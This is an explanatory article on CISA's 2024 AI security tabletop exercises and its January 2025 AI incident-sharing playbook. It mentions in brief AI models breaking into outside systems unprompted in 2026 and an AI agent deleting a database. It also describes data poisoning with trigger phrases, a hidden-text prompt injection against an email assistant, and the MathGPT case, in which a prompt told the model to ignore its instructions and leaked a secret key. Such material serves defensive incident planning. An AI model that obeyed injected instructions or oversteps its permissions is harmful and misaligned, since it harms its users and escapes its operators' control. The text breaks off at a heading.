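# Government tabletop exercises for AI security incidents and the playbooks that followed

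## Tabletop exercises, cyber incidents and playbooks: the basics

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say how they would respond as an invented crisis unfolds. Emergency planners run them for floods and epidemics, and security teams run them for computer break-ins. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises in which AI companies and government officials talked through an attack on an AI system. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook, a document that sets out in advance who should do what in an incident and what information they should share. France held a larger exercise the following month, and other allied governments wrote their own guidance.

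Nearly everything in the government exercises and playbooks for AI security incidents came from ordinary computer security, where the intruder is usually human. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside systems without being told to, which made it a practical question how much of the borrowed method still applied.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

The standard American description of the format is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Planners set objectives, then write a scenario to serve them. During the exercise, a facilitator describes the situation at a simulated moment. For example, it is Tuesday morning and customers are complaining that a bank's chatbot has shown them other people's balances. The facilitator then gives the players a list of problems. Players respond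 as they would in their real jobs, so the company lawyer speaks as the company lawyer. The group discusses the problems, sometimes in breakout rooms, and FEMA wants organisers to remind everyone that no one will be blamed for mistakes.

An inject is a new piece of information that the organisers give the players during the exercise to move the story on, such as a journalist's email about the leak or a second company's report of the same fault. FEMA defines the word in terms of live exercises, in which a controller delivers each inject at a set time with a note of the expected reaction, but people who run tabletops use it too. After an inject, the players discuss questions such as who may switch the chatbot off, whom the bank rings first, and what it may tell them.

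Evaluators watch the exercise and take notes. Under CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), they may not prompt the players or answer their questions, so that they can observe what the players would do without help. Immediately after the exercise, the players hold a "hot wash", a short meeting in which they say whether it met its objectives, what went well and which gaps need attention. The organisers then write an after-action report. FEMA pairs this report with an improvement plan, which gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

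The State of Oregon's *TTX Facilitator Handbook Template* warns that poor facilitation is often the reason a tabletop exercise fails to meet its objectives or produces no useful written insights.

### What a discussion can and cannot show

FEMA groups tabletops with seminars, workshops and games as discussion-based exercises. In its other group, people act in real time. A drill tests a single function, such as restoring a backup, against a set standard. In a functional exercise, managers work under realistic pressure, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. A full-scale exercise actually moves them. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) make the same distinction in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, a US government guide quoted at length in Jamk's *What is a cyber exercise*. They write that a tabletop does not involve deploying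 equipment.

Talking through an incident is a good way to expose confusion between the people involved. Two agencies may each believe that the other will warn the public. A company may find that nobody present has the authority to shut down a paying customer's service, or that its contract forbids it to pass on evidence investigators would want. It is better to discover these problems in an exercise than during a break-in. CISA's two AI exercises had mostly similar aims. According to the agency's page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it wanted to learn what companies and governments could usefully tell one another, and where their response plans fell short.

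A tabletop gives much weaker evidence about machines. If a player says her team would take a compromised model offline within ten minutes, nobody times the team as they would in a drill. The claim is only written down, and it may be wrong in ways she can't know. A tabletop also barely tests detection, because the facilitator announces the intrusion, whereas real victims can go weeks without noticing one. FEMA lists "validate plans and procedures" among the goals of a tabletop, but that can only mean that the plan held up in a discussion among informed people.

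Participants also have little time to speak. CISA said that its June 2024 exercise brought more than 50 experts together for four hours, which leaves each of them under five minutes on average, even before counting the facilitator's time. FEMA addresses these limits with a programme lasting several years, in which each exercise builds on the last and becomes more complex. A tabletop belongs near the start.

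### The incident-response cycle

The players rehearse incident response, the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and reporting a security incident. The main American guide comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, and private firms follow it voluntarily. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the guide's third revision and replaced a version from 2012. It came out in April 2025, after the American exercises and the January playbook.

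The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases. An organisation prepared for incidents; detected and analysed them; contained the damage, removed the cause and recovered; and then drew lessons to improve its preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an organisation may need the lessons from an incident before recovery is complete.

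Revision 3 therefore divides the work among six "functions" from NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The last column of the table below applies them to an invented ransomware attack, in which criminals scramble a hospital's files and demand money to restore them.

| Function | What it covers | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy and authority | The board has decided who may shut down the records system |
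| Identify | Understanding current risks, and improving | Staff know which machines run outdated software |
| Protect | Safeguards against those risks | Technicians keep backups offline |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | An analyst sees files turning unreadable at night and confirms an attack |
| Respond | Action on a detected incident | The team isolates infected machines and notifies the authorities |
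| Recover | Restoring systems and operations | Technicians rebuild the records from backups |

Only Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Govern, Identify and Protect are everyday risk management that also prepares an organisation for an incident. Improvement runs alongside all six functions, so a team can pass on a lesson the day it learns it. The cycle assumes there is an adversary to keep out, and every example incident that Nelson and colleagues give begins with an attacker.

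They also left out most of the practical detail of handling an incident, because it changes too often and differs too much between organisations for one fixed document to cover. That detail belongs in an organisation's own procedures, which many organisations write as playbooks. NIST uses the term for a set of steps that people perform in a particular situation. Organisations should back their playbooks with an incident policy that specifies, among other things, which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down technology. For a company whose product is an AI model, such a decision could halt the whole business.

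### What US law counts as an incident

These response procedures start only when somebody decides that an incident has occurred. Congress has defined "incident" more than once. The definition that governs CISA's work is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) for the agency's part of federal law, and the January 2025 playbook builds on it to define an AI incident. It covers any event that actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", a computer system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it.

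Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three traditional goals of computer security, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security sets out what each means. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see or disclose information. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, breaches confidentiality even if the original still works. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, so secretly altering the weights would breach it. Availability means timely and reliable access, which an attacker can block by flooding a service with requests until customers cannot get through.

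An event that puts information in imminent jeopardy counts as an incident even if it does no damage, so an intruder who holds an administrator's password but has not yet used it has already caused one. For compulsory incident reporting, Congress used a narrower term in the U.S. Code, "cyber incident", which excludes occurrences that threaten a system imminently but not actually.

The phrase "without lawful authority" separates incidents from permitted actions that have the same effects. A technician who turns off her employer's server for maintenance makes it unavailable, and police with a warrant may read confidential files, but neither has caused an incident. An employee who opens records he has no right to see may well have caused one. Neither list of definitions explains the phrase further. It is easy to apply to a stranger with a stolen password, but harder to apply to software that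 misuses a login its owner supplied, because the access was lawful at the start and someone has to decide when it stopped being lawful.

A second part of the information-security law's definition partly avoids this difficulty. It also counts as an incident any violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies, and no one has to show that any data was in jeopardy. Nelson and colleagues use this wider definition in the NIST guide. A company that follows NIST could therefore log an incident that falls outside the definition CISA works under.

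CISA's statute also excludes from its definition of "cybersecurity threat" any action that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. Someone who coaxes a public chatbot into writing forbidden text has probably violated those terms, but that alone would not make the action a cybersecurity threat under the statute.

### Three ways to attack an AI system

AI systems run on ordinary computers, which attackers break into in the usual ways. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own, and a few of these come up repeatedly in the exercises and guidance.

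Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that a model misbehaves, often only when the input contains a hidden trigger. For example, a model might learn to read road signs from photographs. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker and labels each one "speed limit". The finished model reads normal stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but misreads any stop sign with the sticker.

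In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This requires no access to the training data. For example, if an AI office assistant reads incoming mail, a stranger can send a message with a line in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The user does not see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the message and cannot reliably distinguish material to summarise from instructions to carry out.

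In a software supply-chain attack, an intruder compromises a supplier, and the supplier's customers then install the tampered software themselves. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations had installed the updates, including US government departments. AI developers face the same risk from software, and they also download other people's models and datasets. A poisoned dataset can therefore reach a company without anyone breaking into the company's systems.

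### CISA, the JCDC and voluntary sharing

Supply-chain attacks also show why one victim's knowledge is valuable to others. Someone who hears from all the affected customers can recognize an attack where each customer sees only an oddity on its own network. Nelson and colleagues write that service providers may spot malicious activity sooner than any one client because they can compare events across clients.

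In the United States, CISA tries to play that part for the whole country. Congress created the agency within the Department of Homeland Security in November 2018. Its job includes giving victims of cyber incidents technical help and working out who else might be at risk. Federal law allows the department to issue compulsory security directions to other federal agencies, but CISA has no comparable power over private networks. Private firms own most of the power grids, hospitals and data centres it exists to protect, as well as nearly all the leading AI models. If someone steals or corrupts a model, the evidence will be on a company's machines, and the government may learn of it only if the company chooses to report it.

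Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. An admission can bring lawsuits and frighten customers, and the technical details may help a competitor. Congress tried to reduce these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, called the 2015 information-sharing law from here on because it shares the agency's initials. The law gave legal protection to companies that share "cyber threat indicators", a broad category that includes signs of hostile probing, methods of defeating a security control and descriptions of the harm an incident has done.

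Much of the sharing happens through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. In the defence act that became law in January 2021, Congress told CISA to set up an office for planning cyber defence jointly with industry, which led CISA to launch the JCDC that August. A later offshoot, JCDC.AI, brings together AI developers, firms that sell AI security products and operators of critical infrastructure.

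Members of such a group need to know how far they may share information. Senders can show this with labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, which the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. Information marked RED is only for the individuals who receive it. AMBER information may go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, while AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN information may go to the wider security community, and CLEAR information may go to anyone.

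AI became part of CISA's work in late 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required agencies to work with CISA to assess how using AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. Two weeks later CISA published its Roadmap for AI, which covered both the security of AI systems and the agency's own use of them. Later in November it issued guidelines for secure AI development with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from more than a dozen other countries. When CISA announced its first AI tabletop in June 2024, it presented the exercise as part of carrying out the roadmap.

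## The two American exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA and its industry partnership, the JCDC, gathered AI companies and federal agencies at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA described the meeting as the federal government's first tabletop with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, opened it, and Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division closed it. A second exercise followed in San Francisco in September. Much more is known about the first because CISA published the scenario.

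### Who came to Reston

After the exercise, CISA named thirteen participating companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM, Scale AI and Palantir built AI or supplied the computing behind it. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sold network security, and Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Cranium specialized in protecting AI systems. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported fifteen companies. Google, Anthropic and Meta, which were building some of the strongest models of the time, are not on CISA's list. If CyberScoop's count is right, CISA left two participants unnamed, so at least one of those three was absent.

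The government participants were the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Justice. CyberScoop also lists the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit that counters foreign hackers. The national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

Most of the named companies build AI, host it or defend it. Few resemble the ordinary buyer, such as a water utility that installs another company's AI product and first notices a problem when the product misbehaves. CISA planned to correct this in the second exercise by inviting "AI integrators", its term for operators of critical infrastructure that build AI into their own systems.

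### What CISA wanted from the day

On its page for the exercise series, CISA lists four objectives:

1. Explore what companies and governments could tell one another about a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.
2. Examine how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident", meaning one that unfolds in several steps.
3. Identify what industry and government should improve in their AI response plans, their information sharing and their resilience during and after an incident.
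4. Assess the capabilities, needs and priorities of the federal government, industry and international participants for sharing information and working together.

Three of the four objectives mention information sharing by name. Their verbs are "explore", "examine", "identify" and "assess", so the exercise had no pass mark. That is reasonable for a first meeting between people who mostly had not worked together, but it meant nobody could later say whether the players had done well.

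CISA also had to decide what would count as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, then the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that the threat might be to the AI system itself or to another system that an AI had created. That description would exclude a criminal's use of a chatbot to write more convincing fraud emails, unless the emails led to an attack on an AI system. It would also exclude a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice with no attacker involved.

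The discussion seems to have been broader than the definition. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* quotes Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at Palo Alto Networks, who said the players had also speculated about future attack methods "leveraging AI".

### Sixty-four days in four hours

CISA did not disclose the exercise's scenario at first, which Axios reported is standard practice for tabletops, and CyberScoop could say only that there were three modules. On 18 June, five days after the exercise, WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing security information, told American water utilities in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) that CISA had published the scenario document used during play. WaterISAC encouraged its members to run the scenario themselves. For each module, the document gives the injects, the discussion questions and the outcomes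 that CISA hoped the discussion would reach.

The story runs from Day 1 to Day 64, so the players had less than four real minutes for each fictional day. It starts with an alert about phishing, which means sending messages that impersonate someone trustworthy, usually to get a password or persuade the reader to open a harmful file. It also involves an AI email filter with the invented name Spam-A-Less.

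An AI filter makes a good opening problem because its failures are hard to interpret. An older filter follows rules that people have written, so when it lets a bad message through, a technician can look up which rule was missing. An AI filter learns from many messages labelled as wanted or unwanted, and when it misses one, there may be no rule to look up. Because every filter misses some bad messages, a security team can't tell from a single one whether it is an ordinary mistake or the first sign of an attack, and the response does not begin until somebody decides which it is.

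LightningChat, a fake AI model, comes next. Organisations routinely download other people's models, often with little to judge them by except the name and the publisher's account. A fake model may behave badly when someone uses it, or the download may carry ordinary malicious software, since some common model file formats can run code when a user opens them. A team that finds such a file has to establish where it came from and what it affected. The team also has good reason to suspect that other organisations have the same file, so this is an obvious time to share a warning.

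The part of the scenario most specific to AI is a dataset poisoned with a trigger phrase, which works like the yellow sticker on the stop signs. To fool an email filter, an attacker might add fraudulent messages to the training data, each containing the words "per the spring review" and labelled safe, and later put those words in every email he sends to get them past the filter.

The poisoned data also makes it harder to find the root cause, the original fault that made the rest possible. In an ordinary break-in, investigators work back from the damage to the moment the intruder got in. But someone may have poisoned a dataset months before Day 1, at another organisation, leaving no trace in the victim's own records.

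The scenario then moves to a covert theft of data, after which the players have to consider briefing the board and what to share outside the company. In a board briefing, technical staff have to explain an incident they may not yet understand to directors who want to know whether the product is safe to leave running. The company then has to decide how much of what it told the directors to share with the government, its customers and its competitors.

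CISA's questions to the players cover the same concerns, namely detection (whether anyone would have noticed, and how), root cause and sharing. If a utility runs the exercise, its facilitator can compare the staff's answers with the published outcomes, which describe what CISA hoped to hear. CISA wrote these outcomes for use in the discussion, so they don't record what people from OpenAI or the FBI said in Reston.

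### The newcomers in Module 3

For Module 3, CISA brought in government players who had heard nothing of the story so far, which was probably the best idea in the design. Anyone who had sat through the first two modules would have known about the trigger phrase and the stolen data, and would have filled any gap in a company's account without noticing. The new players knew only what the companies told them, like a real official receiving a first phone call. If a company's player left out the name of the dataset, they did not have it.

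The arrangement also tested the rules for passing information on. A cautious company will choose RED, the strictest label in the Traffic Light Protocol, and officials who join the incident late may then learn nothing from colleagues who were there at the start. FIRST, the forum that maintains the protocol, allows RED when recipients cannot act effectively on the information without significant risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations. Almost any fact about a compromised AI product would damage its maker's reputation, so the standard gives company lawyers wide discretion to choose RED.

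The test was still easier than a real incident, because the newcomers knew they had come to an exercise about an AI incident. An official who answers the phone on a normal working day has no such warning.

### A person behind every failure

In the published scenario, a human attacker causes every AI failure and is responsible for both the fake model and the poisoned data. The search for a root cause therefore always leads to an intruder, and the players could respond in familiar ways, by finding out how he got in, shutting him out and warning others who might be next. No player had to deal with a model that had done damage by acting autonomously.

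This was a defensible choice in June 2024. Romans told Axios that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now", and companies were seeing phishing, malicious downloads and data theft. CISA was also trying to get security staff and AI developers to understand each other, which is easier with a familiar kind of attacker. But the exercise didn't examine the players' plans for the other kind of failure.

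### What the participants took away

The most concrete reported result is a list of contacts. Romans said the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to call at each company when something goes wrong with an AI system, and had helped the companies work out whom to call in government. A company that has to search for the right official during a break-in loses time it needs. Romans also told CyberScoop that CISA was establishing a common vocabulary, because some of the AI firms, unlike the JCDC's older members, were new to this kind of work.

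Cisco published a participant's account with a list of lessons. It recommends that governments and companies collaborate, set up the good information-sharing channels they need to detect attacks early, and hold exercises regularly. It also stresses the AI supply chain, since attackers increasingly target the free models and software libraries that developers build on. These lessons are sensible, but nearly all of them could have been written before the exercise, and the list includes nothing that went wrong during it.

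Joseph Lucas, in *Thoughts*, is more useful because he disagrees with the premise. His undated notes do not make clear which of the two exercises he attended. He supported the JCDC's AI group from early on, thinks CISA ran the exercise very well and wants more exercises. But he argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve because it covers many kinds of information and many pairs of sender and receiver. He would start by asking what each party lacks that another has. He suspects that the channels may already be adequate, and that people keep quiet because the risks of speaking seem to outweigh the benefits.

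An AI supplier that discovers a poisoned dataset might sensibly tell each participant in the exercise something different. The other AI companies could use the warning, but they are the supplier's competitors. Some participants may be customers who might cancel their contracts, and one may be the firm that supplied the data. Among the government participants, Lucas notes, the Justice Department can prosecute people, while the Defense Department has an entirely different mission. He says he can imagine situations in which he would go to any of the organisations at the exercise, but finds it hard to write one rule for telling all of them at once. He proposes finer-grained arrangements, including ways to remove sensitive details from a report before sharing it, though he accepts that CISA had to start somewhere.

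This is a problem for three of CISA's four objectives. An exercise is much better at testing whether people know how to share information than whether they would share it in a real incident, because nothing a player discloses about an invented company can lead to a lawsuit or a lost sale.

### Whether AI incidents are a separate kind

Lucas's first impression was that an AI security incident is mostly like any other cyber incident. He sees AI as a technique that will spread through medicine, finance and security, and he expects each field's existing procedures to work for it, even if events move faster. On this view, a hospital with a compromised AI system should use the channels hospitals already have, and a special AI group is less important than it looks. Participants who spoke to Axios, however, said that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from the usual hack.

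CISA's own scenario partly supports each side. A security team from 2010 would have recognised most of it. Phishing and covert data theft are old techniques, and the fake model is a new version of the malicious download. Lucas's advice to assume that an intruder will get in, and to detect, contain and recover faster, applies to these attacks without any change for AI.

The poisoned dataset is harder to fit into the usual incident response cycle. One of the standard ways to recover from an attack is to restore a clean backup. But if the training data was poisoned, every saved copy of the finished model contains the hidden trigger, and restoring a backup brings it back. The victim has to find the bad examples and retrain the model, or fall back on an older model that wasn't trained on them. If the victim bought the model, it can probably do neither and must wait for the supplier. The general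 cycle still applies, but a team that knows only the ordinary recovery step would get it wrong.

### San Francisco, September 2024

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its new headquarters. The company reports that more than 90 experts attended from government, the financial sector, technology firms and leading AI companies. CISA used the exercise to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems.

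The change of participants was an improvement. A bank that runs a model from an outside supplier will often see the symptoms of an attack first, such as a fraud detector that starts approving strange payments. The supplier may hold the records that would explain those symptoms. Neither can work out alone what happened, and their contract may not oblige either to help the other. Judging by the named participants, suppliers were far better represented than customers at the Reston exercise.

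A draft also gives players something definite to argue about. When they try to follow it, they can discover that a form requires facts nobody has in the first hours, or that two readers understand a definition differently. This is close to the best use of a tabletop, since watching people try to follow a draft gives fair evidence of whether it is clear.

Scale AI's account does not describe the exercise's scenario, but it partly answers Lucas's question by dividing AI security into layers. The inner layers cover work on the model itself, during training and the testing that follows. The outermost layer is where a company connects the model to its ordinary computers and databases, for instance so that a chatbot can look up documents before it answers. Scale AI believes traditional security can contribute most at this outer layer, through monitoring, detection and incident response. That seems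 right, but the poisoned dataset belongs to the inner layers, where traditional methods help least.

CISA's attendance figures for the first exercise, in Reston, are inconsistent. Its June 2024 announcement gave more than 50 experts, while its *2024 Year in Review* gives more than 100. In *United in Cyber Defense*, Jeff Greene, then the agency's head of cybersecurity, put the total for both exercises at more than 150. The higher figure for Reston is probably a mistake. More than 90 people attended the San Francisco exercise, so the lower figure fits Greene's total better, unless several dozen people attended both.

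### The missing findings

As of September 2025, CISA's page for the series offered only one document to download, the scenario for the first exercise. No scenario for the second exercise or after-action report for either seems to have appeared elsewhere. It is unclear whether the San Francisco players worked through a new scenario or a revised version of the first. CISA does sometimes reuse its material. According to Greene, it ran a tabletop for open-source software developers twice in 2024.

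CISA was much more open about Cyber Storm IX, which it held in April 2024, two months before the Reston exercise. It was the latest in a series of national exercises that began in 2006. Over 2,200 people from more than 200 organisations took part over three days, including 35 federal departments and agencies and 11 partner nations. They played from their own workplaces, responding to a fictional group of hackers, the "NS9 Snakes", who exploited badly configured cloud services. The public after-action report, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), sets out eight findings drawn from observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefings, and follows each with recommendations from the participants.

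Players did not have a good understanding of the federal arrangements for coordinating a response to a major incident, and they wanted simpler ways to report to the federal government. CISA concluded that companies might report attacks sooner if the government shared information with them more widely and quickly. That conclusion bears directly on Lucas's suspicion about incentives, and it came from an exercise more than twenty times the size of either AI tabletop.

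Another finding was that many cloud customers had misunderstood how they and their providers divide the work of security. They were surprised to learn during play that a provider can see little of what a customer keeps on the provider's machines, so the customer has to detect and handle many incidents itself. Companies that rent AI models could easily make the same mistake about their suppliers. The published record does not show whether anyone made it in San Francisco.

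The comparison is a little unfair to the AI exercises. Congress authorised Cyber Storm as the national cyber exercise, with the staff and long planning that implies, while the AI tabletops lasted hours and were partly a way for participants to get to know each other. Companies may also speak more freely if they know no report will follow. But CISA could have published findings without naming companies, as it did in the Cyber Storm report.

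The agency later credited the exercises without saying what it had learned from them. Greene writes that they produced "critical insights that shaped the playbook". In the press release for the finished document, CISA says they supplied "real-world scenarios" that helped refine it, though that description doesn't fit Spam-A-Less well. In June 2024 CISA was calling the document the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook and promising it by the end of the year. It came out in January 2025 as the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. CISA has not explained the new title or identified any passage that it rewrote because of what the players said.

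## The January 2025 playbook: what it asks for and what it excludes

On 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The 33-page playbook covers only how to tell CISA and its partners about security problems in AI systems. It explains what a company can report during a break-in, where to send the report and which laws protect the sender, but not how to get the intruder out.

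### Authors and status

The JCDC wrote the playbook with 21 companies, other federal agencies and the national cyber agencies of Britain and Australia. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) names Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. So Anthropic and Google, neither of which was on CISA's list of companies at Reston, had joined by the time the playbook was finished. CISA credits about 150 specialists at the two exercises with shaping the text. Axios also reports that participants in San Francisco rehearsed a response to an AI security incident aimed at the financial sector.

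Everything in the playbook is voluntary. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), an eleven-page companion, states that the document creates no policy, imposes no requirement and overrides no existing legal duty. A company can therefore ignore the playbook without penalty, but one that follows it fully may still owe a separate report to a regulator. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which explains the 2015 information-sharing law, warns companies that voluntary sharing does not satisfy duties under a statute, regulation or contract.

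### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

Under CISA's definition, an event is an AI cybersecurity incident if it puts an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability in actual or imminent danger "without lawful authority". The definition also covers any other system the AI enables or creates, and the information stored on any of these systems. Most of the wording comes from CISA's statute, with AI systems in place of computer systems generally.

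The definition is broader than it looks because it extends to systems that an AI has created. Suppose a company uses a model to write its payroll program, and a flaw in the program lets a thief read everyone's salary. The theft counts as an AI cybersecurity incident even though the thief never accessed the model. As models write more software, more ordinary break-ins could qualify.

For the Reston exercise in June 2024, CISA had used a different test. It required a disruption to the AI system's behaviour that needed someone to intervene, and it did not include the phrase "without lawful authority". Four hypothetical cases show the effect of the change.

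| Case | June 2024 scope | January 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and the model keeps working | Outside, because the model behaves normally | Inside |
| Poisoned training data makes an email filter pass fraudulent messages | Inside | Inside |
| An AI assistant deletes a customer database by mistake, using the login its owner gave it | Probably inside | Doubtful |
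| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, with no attacker involved | Outside | Outside |

Dropping the requirement for disrupted behaviour was an improvement, because the theft of model weights may be the most expensive thing that can happen to an AI developer, and customers wouldn't notice it.

The addition of "without lawful authority" is harder to judge. The assistant that deleted the database had permission to use it. One could argue that the permission never covered deletion, but then almost any serious mistake by an AI agent becomes a security incident. One could also argue that only people can have or lack lawful authority, in which case the deletion is an accident and CISA's definition doesn't cover it. The definition doesn't settle the question, which became a practical one in the summer of 2026. CISA may have added the phrase only to match the statute it works under.

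### Sharing before anything has gone wrong

CISA wants partners to share information "early and often" because AI systems are complex and root causes may be hard to find. Much of this sharing is supposed to happen when there is no incident. The fact sheet lists malicious activity, trends, assessments and forthcoming publications. Axios adds suspicious behaviour and public reports about new attacker groups.

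For example, a developer might notice that several new accounts are sending its model the same oddly worded question, without knowing why. That observation becomes more significant once CISA hears that three other developers have seen the same question. Or a security firm might send CISA its draft report on a poisoned dataset a week before publication, so that users of the dataset hear about the problem before other criminals do.

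Staff at a large AI company see odd behaviour all day, and a category such as "trends" gives them little help in choosing what to share. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a vague mandate can overwhelm recipients with information they cannot use while the people who most need a warning never get one. The forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, two months after the playbook, and limited it to three categories. Two of them, vulnerabilities and threats, overlap with CISA's. The third covers dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons or at operating autonomously. A developer that discovered such a capability in testing would have nothing to report under the playbook,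 because no attack would have taken place.

### The checklist, and MathGPT as an example

Axios describes two checklists in the playbook, one for attacks in progress and one for newly found vulnerabilities. CISA's fact sheet includes a tear-off version that covers both. JCDC partners can email their answers or submit them through CISA's encrypted web form. Those who use the form should also email a JCDC representative so that someone knows to check it. Organisations outside the JCDC can also email their answers. If a vulnerability is not yet public, CISA wants any working demonstration of the attack submitted through its separate vulnerability-disclosure page, because a leak would show attackers how to exploit it.

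The playbook's example is MathGPT, a small public web app that answered mathematics questions using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Models of that generation were bad at exact arithmetic, so the app had GPT-3 turn each question into a short program, ran the program on its own server and showed the user the answer. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in January 2023 a researcher typed a prompt into the question box telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write different code. The server ran that code, which printed the server's settings, including the secret key the app used to pay for GPT-3. Another prompt produced a program that never finished, and the app froze. The researcher told MathGPT's operators and Streamlit, the company whose software the app used, and they blocked some prompts and replaced the key.

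The tear-off checklist has nine headings, and a report on MathGPT could fill all of them.

| Checklist heading | What a report on MathGPT would contain |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed attack, known first-hand from the person who carried it out |
| How someone first detected it | The researcher told the operators; the way in was the question box |
| Vulnerabilities | The server ran whatever code the model wrote |
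| Affected AI systems | GPT-3, reached over the internet, inside a Streamlit web app |
| Affected users or victims | The operators, who paid for each query, and anyone using the app when it froze |
| Broader impacts | A thief with the key could have used up the app's budget for GPT-3 |
| Mitigations | The operators blocked some prompts and replaced the key |
| Attribution | A researcher who reported the problem; the technique was prompt injection |
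| Technical data | The prompts, with the code and output that came back |

Another company that runs model-written code could act on the vulnerability and prompts rows the same afternoon, while the rest could wait a week. CISA does not rank the headings, but it says it welcomes reports that leave some blank, which is important because victims may know little at first. The checklist is easy to fill in for the MathGPT incident because the attacker knew exactly what he had done and told the victim. After a hostile attack, the operators would at first have known only that their app had frozen and perhaps that their bill had gone up.

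The tear-off version contains about sixty items under its nine headings. Eleven concern the attacker, including identity, tools and attempts to hide evidence, and only three concern what the victim has done about the attack. Several items would fit any malware report, such as changed file extensions and odd Windows registry entries. The items specific to AI are more useful. CISA asks for the model's name, version, source and training data, and for the text of a malicious prompt and the response that shows it worked. It also asks for a list of the outside systems the model may have had direct access to. That list may be the most important part of the report if the model is an agent that can send email and move money.

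Two more cases in the playbook show how much of AI security is ordinary security. Clearview AI sells facial recognition to police forces. In 2020 a security researcher found that anyone could register for an account on the company's password-protected source code repository. The repository contained working login credentials and the keys to cloud storage holding about 70,000 video samples. Nobody had attacked a model, but an intruder with access to training data could have trained one to misidentify people.

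PyTorch is free software that many developers use to build AI models. In the last week of December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, with the same name as a component that test versions of PyTorch needed. Installers on Linux machines fetched the wrong package, which copied sensitive information from the computers where it was installed. Anyone who had installed the test version that week needed to know quickly. This case is the best argument for the reporting CISA asks for, because a report from the first victim to notice could have helped all the others.

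In all three cases a person was responsible, as in the Reston scenario, even if two of those people were researchers.

### What CISA does with a report

CISA first combines a new report with information it already has and tries to confirm the report. Its analysts work out what happened, remove details that identify the victim, and add context, such as a link to a known group of attackers. CISA then decides which defensive action to take. It may share the analyzed information with companies, federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, as far as the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label allows.

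When a threat needs more than a routine warning, the playbook provides for "enhanced coordination". The fact sheet lists eight things CISA may do, alone or in combination:

- share information that helps others detect or prevent the attack;
- expose and disrupt the attackers' methods and infrastructure;
- coordinate strategies against malicious infrastructure;
- identify victims and notify them;
- share detection tools;
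- publish threat intelligence;
- offer its own services in advance of an attack;
- reassess the threat as it develops and respond to it.

If MathGPT's operators had sent in their report, CISA might have looked for other apps that ran model-written code and warned their owners, but it would not have been obliged to. The playbook describes what the agency may do and does not promise the sender a reply by any particular time. DHS and DOJ point out that a company that shares information under the 2015 information-sharing law gains no right to receive any in return.

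The law requires the Department of Homeland Security to automatically relay the indicators it receives to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lucas had found it hard to write one rule for notifying such different recipients, but a company that emails an indicator to CISA in effect notifies most of them at once.

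### Which information the law protects

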